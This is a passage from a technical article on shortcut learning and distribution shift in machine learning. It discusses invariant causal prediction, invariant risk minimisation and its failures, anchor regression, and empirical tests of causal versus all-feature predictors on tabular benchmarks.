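The generative classifier did better on the hard cases every time, but by varying amounts. For blond hair, balancing the classes in ordinary training raised accuracy on the hard cases to 68.9%, almost as high as the generative classifier's. For online comments, the only language task, the generative classifier's overall accuracy was 11 points lower. The two approaches also used different kinds of network, so it is harder to attribute the whole gain to the training objective. Li and colleagues tested several explanations, however,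 and concluded that the objective was responsible.

By Bayes' theorem, a perfect generative classifier and a perfect ordinary classifier would give the same p(y | x) on the training distribution, so both would use the ink around a skin lesion. The advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from what imperfect models learn from limited data. That may well be enough when the intended features are sufficient to predict the label and training merely stops too early.

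Large multimodal models, which take both text and images as input, can also behave unexpectedly on medical tasks. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4o judged whether skin lesions were malignant. It did about equally well for patients with light and dark skin. When the prompt also contained a few worked examples, it improved for dark skin and got worse for light skin. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. These results show that very broad training did not prevent the problem, and that a few examples in a prompt can change a model's errors without retraining. They don't show how often current systems have the same problem, because both models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

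A saliency map can highlight a marker in the corner of an image, but not a property of the whole image, such as brightness. Janizek and colleagues therefore developed a method that tests thousands of visual concepts at once. A second model scores how well each word, such as "red", describes each image in a set. The method then finds the direction in the classifier's internal activity that best tracks each word, and measures how much a small step in that direction would change the predicted probability of malignancy. The concepts with the largest effects are candidate shortcuts, which the researchers then check by editing images.

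The method was tested on artificial images for which the correct answer was known. One feature had a strong negative correlation with the label in training but a positive one in the images used for the audit. A method that only compared features with the model's outputs identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly in 18% of runs, because it picked up the correlation in the audit images. The new method was correct in 92% of runs. It did not work for features of position, such as whether an object was on the left or right of the image, so it could miss a shortcut like the coin at the end of the level.

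## Predicting from causes and invariant relations

Tests such as moving a coin or swapping an X-ray marker only expose shortcuts that somebody already suspects. An alternative is to build the model on relations that should hold everywhere. In the factory example, predicting the disease from dust exposure (C) alone gave an error of 1 whatever happened to the cough score (S), while predicting it from 0.2C + 0.8S gave errors ranging from 0.2 to 5.96.

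### The argument for causal predictors

The general argument has four premises:

1. The mechanism that produces the target, Y := f(C, U), is the same in every environment, and so is the distribution of its noise U.
2. The data include all of Y's direct causes, C.
3. U is independent of C in every environment.
4. Everything else may change arbitrarily, including the distribution of C and the mechanisms behind all the other features.

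The first three premises imply that p(y | c) is an invariant relation. Among cases with C = c, the target Y is f(c, U), and U has the same distribution everywhere. The average of Y given C = c, written g(c), is therefore also the same everywhere.

The fourth premise makes g the best predictor in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) proved in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that no continuous function f of all the features X has a lower value of

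max E[(Y − f(X))²]

than g has, where the maximum runs over every environment that keeps p(y | c) as it is.

For any environment Q, premise 4 allows a second environment in which C and Y have the same joint distribution as in Q, but the other features are drawn independently of both. In the second environment, the other features don't help predict Y, so a predictor f that also uses them has at least as much error as g. The error of g is the same in both environments. Since this holds for every Q, f's worst-case error can't be lower than g's.

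In the factory example, this second environment is one where the clinic assigns cough scores at random, with the same spread as before. The error of 0.2C + 0.8S is then 0.64 + 1 + 0.64 × 2.25 = 3.08. If a faulty instrument instead gives every worker the same score, 10 points above the old average, the error is 65.64, and it grows without limit as that score moves further from the old average.

The theorem covers only the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also studied the average error in a linear model where one feature is an effect of Y and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. If the strength varies around zero, the causal predictor's average error is no higher than that of a model trained on pooled data from all the environments. If the strength varies around a nonzero value, this is guaranteed only when the variation is large enough.

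The second premise is probably the hardest to satisfy, since data rarely include every cause. Zuo and Wang (2026) spell out the consequence in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. If H stands for the unmeasured causes and C for the measured ones, then in environment e

pₑ(y | c) = Σ p(y | c, h) pₑ(h | c)

where the sum runs over the values h of H. The first factor is the unchanged mechanism, but the second can differ between environments, and then p(y | c) differs too. Norwegian and Austrian weather stations at the same altitude had different temperatures for this reason.

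In their example, Y := H + C + noise, and a further feature X := H − C + noise is a proxy for the unmeasured H. All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. C alone predicts Y with a mean squared error of 2. Adding the proxy gives the predictor 1.5C + 0.5X, with an error of 1.5. If the average of H then rises by 2, the error of the causal predictor rises to 6, while the error of the predictor with the proxy rises only to 2.5, because X increases with H. If instead the variance of the proxy's noise increases by 4, the causal predictor's error stays at 2 and the other predictor's error rises to 2.5. So when a cause is missing, dropping the non-causal feature protects against changes in that feature's noise but makes the error considerably larger when the missing cause shifts.

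### Finding causes by comparing environments

The argument assumes that somebody knows the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it around to find them. If the target's relation to its direct causes is the same in every environment, then a set of features whose relation to the target changes cannot be the full set of direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

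1. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test whether the target's relation to that set is the same in all environments. A simple linear version fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Discard every set that the test rejects.
3. Report only the features that belong to all the remaining sets.

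Suppose there is a second factory where dust exposure varies more (C has variance 4) and the cough score is noisier (U₂ has variance 1). With unlimited data, the best linear predictors and their errors are:

| Features | First factory | Second factory | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | No |
| C | C, error 1 | C, error 1 | Yes |
| S | 0.89S, error 0.22 | 0.83S, error 0.83 | No |
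| C and S | 0.2C + 0.8S, error 0.2 | 0.5C + 0.5S, error 0.5 | No |

Only C remains, so ICP identifies dust as a cause. ICP can be used without knowing what differs between the factories, provided that nobody has interfered with the disease itself.

The third step matters when several sets pass. If the second factory differed only in its dust, C and S together would also pass, because 0.2C + 0.8S would be the best predictor in both factories. ICP would again report C, the only variable in both passing sets.

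If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every feature that ICP reports is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes is among the sets tested, and ICP accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. ICP reports only the features shared by all accepted sets, so whenever it accepts the true set, every reported feature belongs to that set. Errors in testing the other sets don't affect this guarantee, so there is no need to correct for the number of tests, even though 20 features give more than a million sets.

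Peters and colleagues checked this on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. ICP kept its rate of false discoveries to the promised 5%, while the rate for every other method they compared reached 40% or more in some systems. ICP did less well at finding exactly the right set of causes. It was the best method in 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, which uses the shape of the noise to find the direction of causation, was best in 54.

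To keep this guarantee, ICP often reports few causes or none. Suppose the factories differ only in how noisy the cough score is. The disease then has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes the test. ICP reports only features that belong to every passing set, so it reports nothing. This is reasonable, because comparing the factories shows that coughing is not a cause but gives no evidence that dust is one. With a single environment, the empty set always passes. The result can also be empty when two features are nearly interchangeable, such as readings from two dust meters in the same room. With limited data, the set containing only the first meter's reading and the set containing only the second's may both pass, and they share no features.

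More environments help, because each one can only remove sets from the list. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues proved that ICP can identify all the direct causes if every feature has a suitable separate intervention. In some graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

The guarantee fails if the true set is not invariant, for example because an unmeasured cause has shifted. Usually every set then fails the test and ICP returns no features, but a wrong set may pass. Peters and colleagues show that, even if one does, the returned features will be direct or indirect causes of the target rather than effects, under some further assumptions. The environments also must not depend on the target or its effects. For example, splitting the workers by whether they had been in hospital would select on a consequence of the disease.

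An empty set is of little use for prediction because it can predict only the average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose the surviving set that predicts best on held-out data, instead of intersecting the surviving sets. If all the environments are alike, their method uses every feature, while ICP uses none. But their method can exclude only features whose behaviour changed somewhere in the training data. It also assumes that the chosen relation will hold in the next environment, which no test on the training data can confirm.

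### Invariant risk minimisation

These methods start from a list of meaningful features, but images come as pixels, and a pixel does not cause an animal to be a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) suggested learning the features together with a relation that stays the same across settings. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% do in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

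Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, which turns each input into features, such that one and the same classifier w on top of Φ is the best possible in every training environment. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) for each e separately

Solving this exactly is very hard, because checking the condition means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and adds a penalty:

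minimise Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies the predictor's output. If the slope is not zero in some environment, scaling the output up or down would improve the predictions there, so the predictor does not make the best use of its features in that environment. The constant λ sets how heavily a nonzero slope counts against the predictor.

In the second factory above, multiplying 0.2C + 0.8S by 0.91 would lower its error from 0.68 to 0.64, so IRMv1 penalises that predictor. It does not penalise C, because no multiplier lowers C's error in either factory.

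A simpler rule, choosing the predictor whose highest error across the training environments is lowest, does not give the same result. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this rule amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Minimising any weighted average of the two factories' errors still gives the cough score a positive weight.

They tested IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random quarter of labels are flipped, so nobody can do better than 75% from the shapes alone. Each digit is red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test. In training, colour is therefore a better clue than shape. The results, in percentages of correct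 answers, were:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 was about 17 percentage points less accurate than empirical risk minimization in training but about 50 points more accurate in the test. Its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a network trained on images without colour, even though IRMv1 was given no information identifying colour as the problem.

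IRM needed some tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which chose a penalty weight λ of about 91,000, taking effect after 190 training steps. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on digits coloured in a different way and tried two ways of dividing them into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly.

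### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

One weakness of IRM is that its penalty checks only whether multiplying the predictor's output by a constant would reduce the error. A predictor can pass that check in every training environment without being invariant. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, where shape and colour are one bit each. Shape differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour differs from it 20% and 25% of the time in the training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The test error (half the average squared difference between prediction and label) is 0.18 for the full version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for the version of IRM that uses this penalty.

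These figures assume unlimited data, so sampling error cannot explain them. But all three predictors choose labels by shape, and they differ only in how much the colour affects their confidence. The example shows that the shortcut can make IRM worse than ordinary training, but not that IRM would get more labels wrong here.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives more damaging results, because they apply to the IRM objective itself. The paper assumes that some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d "environmental" features have a relation that varies. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d training environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer, there is generally a predictor that satisfies IRM's condition and uses environmental features but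 has a lower training error than the right one, so IRM will prefer it.

Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and two environmental features both have noise of variance 1. In one environment their averages are 3 and 1 times the label, and in another they are 1 and 3 times the label. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum appears invariant because its average is 4 times the label in both environments, with the same noise. In a new environment where both averages change sign, the sum usually has the opposite sign from the label. A third training environment, with averages of 2 and 1 times the label, would have revealed that the sum is not invariant, because its average there is 3 times the label.

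Coloured MNIST has more environments (two) than environmental features (one), which is favourable. Real photographs probably have far more environmental features than there are environments available, since background, lighting, camera and season can all vary.

If the input is a non-linear mixture, even having many training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. It matches the right predictor on nearly all the training data, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and if the correlations there are reversed, it is wrong almost every time. This proves that IRM's objective does not exclude such a predictor, but it does not show that a network trained in the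 usual way would end up with it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all these results to several proposed replacements for IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

Later work has fixed part of this. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a counterpart to IRM called MRI and compares them on two versions of Coloured MNIST. On the first, the test loss was 0.73 for ordinary training, 0.47 for the better of two versions of IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI. A model that could not use colour got 0.24. On the second, IRMv1 got 0.69, the same loss as a model that gives every label a probability of one half, while MRI got 0.64 and the colour-blind model 0.58. MRI therefore improved on IRMv1 in both tests, but the tests still contain only a single, planted shortcut.

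There has been more progress with measured features than with pixels. Zuo and Wang report that in 2024 Fan and others developed a form of least squares that estimates invariant linear relations, with guarantees of finding the right variables.

### A compromise when changes are limited

The worst case in the minimax theorem includes instruments that score everyone 10 points too high, or even a million points too high. If such changes won't happen, ignoring the cough score discards useful information. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method between ordinary least squares and the causal predictor.

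Their method needs an anchor, A, a variable from outside the system that shifts some of the others, such as the hospital or the year. Let R be the prediction error, Y minus the prediction, and let R_A be the part of it that a linear function of A can explain. Anchor regression chooses the linear predictor that minimises

E[(R − R_A)²] + γ E[R_A²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that vary with the anchor. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal effects if the anchor influences Y only through the measured features and is unrelated to any hidden common causes. If the anchor also influences Y directly or through a hidden common cause, the result is no longer causal, but the predictions are still robust to shifts of the kind the anchor produced.

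Suppose that half the workers in the original factory go to a clinic that scores coughs 0.5 points too high, and the other half to one that scores them 0.5 points too low. The records show which clinic each worker used, but the predictor doesn't use this information. These are the errors when a new clinic has a bias of its own:

| Predictor | No bias | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 2 | Bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
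| γ = 1: 0.33C + 0.67S | 0.22 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 44.7 |
| γ = 16: 0.81C + 0.19S | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4.29 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle predictor has the lowest worst-case error if the bias can be as large as 2, four times the bias in the training data. Predicting from C alone is better only if the bias exceeds about 3. In general, γ protects against shifts up to √γ times as large as those the anchor produced in training.

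Choosing γ still requires guessing how large future shifts will be. The protection also covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. No value of γ was designed for a clinic where the sickest workers cough least, because the cough score there depends on the disease in a different way, rather than being shifted by some amount.

### Invariant features that are not causes

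The proof of the minimax theorem relies only on p(y | c) staying the same, not on C causing Y. A set of variables that includes effects of Y can also meet this condition.

A causal graph can show when the relation between a set of features and a target is invariant across environments. The graph needs a variable for the environment, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. The relation is invariant if holding the features fixed blocks every path from the environment to the target. Holding all the target's direct causes fixed blocks these paths wherever the environment's arrows go, as long as none goes to the target itself or to an unmeasured cause of it. If the environment affects only the dust, holding dust and the cough score fixed also blocks every path. But if the environment affects the cough score, the score is a collider, a common effect of the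 environment and the disease. Holding it fixed then opens a path between them, and the relation changes between environments.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. A model predicts the disease from two causes and two symptoms, and has to work in a second group of patients with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, so its relation to the disease shifts between the groups. If the other symptom's relation to the disease stays the same, there are two invariant sets: the causes alone, and the causes together with that symptom. A doctor would want the model to use the second set, because the causes only make the disease more or less likely, while the symptom carries information about who actually has it.

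A model that excluded every effect of a disease could not use the shadow that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray. Some invariant relations also have no obvious causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which links pressure, volume and temperature in every laboratory but does not identify any of them as the cause.

A causal relation can also fail to be invariant, as in the factory where the dust became twice as harmful. Causes are the safer predictors for someone who knows only that the target's own mechanism won't change. Someone who knows more about what will change can often use some of the target's effects as predictors too.

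It is hard to tell a stable symptom from one that hasn't shifted yet. If all the training hospitals served patients with similar skin tones, both symptoms would pass any test of invariance, and a method that picks the most accurate invariant set of symptoms would use both. Avoiding that mistake requires either knowledge of how skin tone affects the symptoms or data from some diagnosed patients in the new group.

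## Tests of causal predictors on real data

When its premises hold, a causal predictor has the best worst-case performance, but this guarantee does not establish how often real environments come close to the worst case. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 real prediction tasks. They found no task where a model restricted to causes predicted better in a new domain than a model that used every available feature.

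### Sixteen prediction tasks

The tasks use tabular data about people, patients and colleges to predict targets such as income, unemployment, voting, diabetes, sepsis and death in hospital. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection for studying distribution shift. Each dataset is divided into domains, or environments. Nastl and Hardt trained models in some domains, then tested them on new cases from those domains and on cases from other domains.

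The features were sorted by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. A feature counts as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The "arguably causal" group includes the causal features, features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the target. A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that it affects the target.

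In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups and there are 25 features:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | sex, education, marital status, having smoked in the past |
| Arguably causal | 17, including those 4 | obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

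The other two features belong to none of these groups. Obesity is only arguably causal. It raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight. Health insurance is anti-causal because diabetes is expensive to treat, which gives patients a reason to get insured.

In some tasks, very few features qualify as causal. Of the 7,491 features in the records for predicting death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed 1,445 as arguably causal and only 5 as causal.

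They trained about 42,000 models for the main results, using ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned every model on the training domains only, as someone would have to do before using the model in a new domain.

On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, up to error bars, both inside and outside the training domains. Models that used the arguably causal features also did better than those that used only the strictly causal ones on all 16 tasks, again up to error bars. Some of these differences may be zero, but none was clearly in the opposite direction.

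On seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than the models with all features. A defender of causal predictors might expect them to lose less, even if they start with lower accuracy. They did so only in predicting death in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

Nastl and Hardt plot four tasks in detail. These are the rough ranges of accuracy across the different feature sets, including a constant guess:

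| Task | Inside the training domains | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87–88% | 82–84% |
| Unemployment | 97% | 95–96% |
| Income | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | 90–96% | 87–89% |

The choice of features matters a lot for predicting income but hardly matters for diabetes, where always answering "no" is right for about seven people in eight. On seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the strictly causal features did little more than predict the majority label. A constant guess does not rely on any correlation that could fail, so its accuracy changes only when the outcome becomes more or less common. Those seven tasks therefore show that the chosen causes were weak predictors, but they provide little evidence about whether the relation between cause and target was stable. Nastl and Hardt also found their main result with balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common outcomes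 equal weight, so the result does not depend on using plain accuracy.

### What effects of the target added

Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

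This combination can occur because accuracy counts only yes-or-no answers. Suppose one person in eight has diabetes, so the odds are 1 to 7. If high blood pressure and heart disease multiply a person's odds by 4, the probability is 4/11, or 36%, and the best answer is "no". If obesity and lack of exercise multiply the odds by 3, the probability is 30% and the best answer is also "no". If the two sets of evidence are independent given the diagnosis, someone with all four has odds of 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. The effects of the disease then change the answer to "yes", although they could not do so alone.

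### Causal algorithms and checks on the sorting

The features were sorted by human judgement, so Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search for causal or invariant relations automatically. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they tested IRM and four related methods. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Algorithms for finding causes rarely returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned causes on one of six tasks, the PC algorithm on four of 14 and FCI on one of 14. Some of the causes they returned were doubtful. PC listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

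Misclassified features do not seem to explain the main finding. Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets clearly beat the full set in new domains.

The exceptions were all in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether the student gets the answer right, so dropping a real cause helped the model generalise. Nastl and Hardt do not explain why. The mix of skills, or how well schools teach each of them, may differ between domains, in which case what a model learns about a skill in one domain could make its predictions less accurate in another.

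### Unmeasured causes

The simplest explanation for the results is that the data lack many of the causes. Sex, education, marital status and past smoking leave out most of what determines who gets diabetes, including genes. The other features can act as proxies for the missing causes.

In the example from Zuo and Wang, where Y := H + C + noise, the feature X := H − C + noise is a proxy for the unmeasured H. For predictors fitted before a change, the errors after it are:

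| Change in the new environment | C alone | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| The average of H moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| C gets extra variance δ² | 2 | 1.5 |
| X gets extra noise of variance δ² | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

In the last row, the proxy stops helping when δ² exceeds 2, where the variance of the noise in X is more than three times its original value. Zuo and Wang simulate values of δ up to 4. At δ = 4, if H has moved, the error is 18 without the proxy and 5.5 with it. If X has become noisier instead, the error is 2 without the proxy and 5.5 with it.

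Missing causes would explain why models using all features did better inside the training domains in Nastl and Hardt's tests. They would also explain why the causal models often lost more accuracy outside those domains, since a proxy for an unmeasured cause picks up part of the change when that cause shifts. But nobody has measured these causes, so the results don't show that they were responsible on any given task.

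Zuo and Wang propose choosing the features separately for each new environment. Their method uses many training environments to learn which patterns in the features indicate that a proxy is still reliable, so it needs no outcomes from the new environment. For example, extra noise in X would raise its variance and weaken its correlation with C.

Some changes cannot be told apart using only the features, X and C, as Zuo and Wang acknowledge. For example, the average of X could rise by 2 because H has risen or because X is being recorded 2 points too high. If H has risen, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If X is being recorded too high, the error is 2 without X and 2.5 with it. Wrongly dropping X therefore adds 3.5 to the error and wrongly keeping it adds 0.5, so in this example it is still better to keep X unless a recording error is at least seven times as likely as a rise in H.

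On real data, their method improved on fixed sets of features in two applications. The gains were small in the application most like Nastl and Hardt's tasks, which was predicting income from census data.

### Hidden confounders that shift

An unmeasured cause is a bigger problem if it also influences the measured causes. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that such confounders are common in real tabular data and that shifts in them explain why using all features works so well.

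Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, and that hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses of a drug. Let U be the severity typical of a hospital, X a patient's dose and Y the patient's recovery:

X := U + noise

Y := X − 3U + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1, and nobody records U. Half the training data come from a hospital with U = −1 and half from one with U = 1. The new hospital has U = 3.

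| Predictor of recovery | Error in training | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, −0.5X | 5.5 | 23.5 |
| True effect of the drug, X | 10 | 82 |
| X − 3 × the hospital's average dose | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary regression gets the direction of the effect wrong, because patients on high doses tend to be in hospitals with sicker patients. Predictions that use the true effect are even worse. They correctly account for what one more unit of the drug would do for a patient, but not for high doses being a sign of severe illness. The third predictor works because the average dose indicates how sick a hospital's patients are, and the new hospital can calculate it before observing any outcomes.

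Reddy and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation. Ordinary regression, IRM and two other methods designed for new environments all learned the wrong direction. Adding summaries of each environment's features corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

They also tested five training methods on eight of the TableShift datasets, using the feature groups of Nastl and Hardt. These are the average accuracies in new domains, in per cent:

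| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (lowers the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (evens out errors across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones gains 6.8 points, while adding all the remaining features gains only 0.3 more. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal set. Most of the improvement therefore came from including features that may well be causes. These figures are much stronger evidence against using only the features one is sure are causes than against using only causes.

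XGBoost's accuracy fell by 11.3 points between old and new domains when it used the causal features, but by only about 8 points when it used either of the larger feature sets. The low scores of IRM and VREx are less informative, because the figures are averages over five random choices of settings and both methods are sensitive to them.

The evidence that the shift was in the confounders is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much each part of the distribution differs between environments, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They found that p(x), p(y), p(x | y) and p(y | x) all differ, as they would if a hidden confounder had shifted. But a change in both the target's mechanism and its causes would produce the same pattern. The paper also lists possible confounders for several datasets, such as state economic policies,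 but these came from asking GPT-4o.

Some of the estimates are also too large to be correct. For seven of the eight datasets, the reported shift in p(y | x) is about 2, but with a yes-or-no target it cannot exceed 1 bit. Writing E for the environment and I for mutual information, the four quantities must satisfy

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For food stamps, the three estimates on the right give 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048, but the reported value is 2.118. Recalculated this way, the shift in p(y | x) ranges from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health coverage. It is above zero for every dataset, which still supports the claim that this relation changes, but the change looks modest for most of them.

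Reddy and colleagues also offer a theorem that supports learning a separate relation for each environment. It applies when a hidden confounder affects both the features and the target, and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. In that case, a prediction's information about the target supposedly equals the information the features carry about it *within* environments, minus the part the prediction doesn't use.

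This does not seem to hold in general. The confounder, the feature and the target could all be nearly always 1 in one region and nearly always 0 in another. The feature would then predict the target almost perfectly across the two regions combined, but the target would barely vary within either one, so the theorem would put the prediction's information near zero. The hospital example shows that learning about environments can help a great deal, but the theorem would need further conditions to show that this is always the best strategy.

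### Benchmarks where the shortcuts still work

Perhaps the test data did not change in the ways that would give causal predictors an advantage. In the factory example, predicting from dust alone beat the trained predictor if the cough score reversed or became more than six times as noisy. If neither happens in the test data, a model that relies on the cough score will predict better.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize the standard tests in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" is the pattern in which, across many models, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the new one. A harmful shortcut should break this pattern, because it raises accuracy on the training distribution and lowers it on the new one. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's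 reliance on spurious features, and shows that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Benchmarks that show the pattern therefore do not meet the conditions. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen describes one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlation has to reverse or become much noisier in the new environment.

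Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they checked still showed "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data also tended to have higher accuracy under changed conditions. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these included image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), where they found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat specialised methods on seven image datasets. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, that result is weak evidence about how well ordinary training works when a correlation the model relies on no longer holds.

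Average scores can hide a model's failures even when the benchmark includes cases that expose them. Suppose a shortcut works for 80% of the new cases and fails for the rest. A model that ignores the shortcut is right 80% of the time in both groups, while a model that relies on it is right 90% of the time where it works and 50% where it fails. The model that relies on the shortcut has the higher average, 82%, although it scores 30 points lower than the other model on a fifth of the cases.

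In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for groups of cases like this and found coherent ones in which accuracy on the line does not hold. Because they searched for such groups, finding some is less surprising than coming across them by chance would be. The groups still matter if they correspond to real kinds of patient or place.

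The size of the shift also affects how much invariance methods gain on similar data. In the original Coloured MNIST test, where the link between colour and label reversed completely, IRM beat ordinary training by about 50 percentage points. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports another version in which ordinary training already performs fairly well. With 500 training examples, accuracy in the new environment was 72% for IRM and 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91% and 90%.

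This criticism would become circular if every benchmark on which ordinary training performs better were judged a bad benchmark, because no result could then count against causal methods. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the shift for reasons that don't depend on which method performs better. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

The tabular tasks look like the kind the critics object to, since the features that raised accuracy in the old domains generally raised it in the new ones too. But Nastl and Hardt asked how well models perform when moved between ordinary domains, and a mild shift is not a defect for that question. A state agency that wants to use another state's model probably faces the kind of shift in these data, but a hospital about to replace its scanners or change its treatment policy may face a different kind.

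### Choosing with a few cases from the new environment

The models described so far had no outcomes from the new environment, but researchers can often collect a few, for instance by diagnosing 50 patients in the new group. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, these diagnoses could show whether using a symptom along with the causes makes predictions better or worse.

Kostin and colleagues work out how many labelled cases this takes in linear regression. Causal knowledge supplies a list of M feature sets that may be invariant. Each set gives one predictor, trained on plentiful data from the old environment. Let n be the number of labelled cases from the new environment and Δ the margin, meaning how much higher a rival's squared error is there than the best candidate's. If every rival's margin is larger than about

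log(M) / n

then their procedure does about as well as the best candidate, provided the old data are plentiful and the distribution of the features has not changed too much. The threshold leaves out a constant that depends on details such as the amount of noise.

A short calculation shows where the 1/n comes from. Let h* be the best candidate and h a rival, and suppose h* is the true average of Y given the features. For one labelled case, the difference between their squared errors is

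(Y − h)² − (Y − h*)² = (h − h*)² − 2(h − h*)(Y − h*)

Its average is the average of (h − h*)², which is Δ. If the noise in Y has variance σ², the last term makes the difference vary from case to case with a standard deviation of about 2σ√Δ. Averaging over n cases divides this by √n, so the margin stands out from the noise once

Δ > 2σ√(Δ/n), or Δ > 4σ²/n

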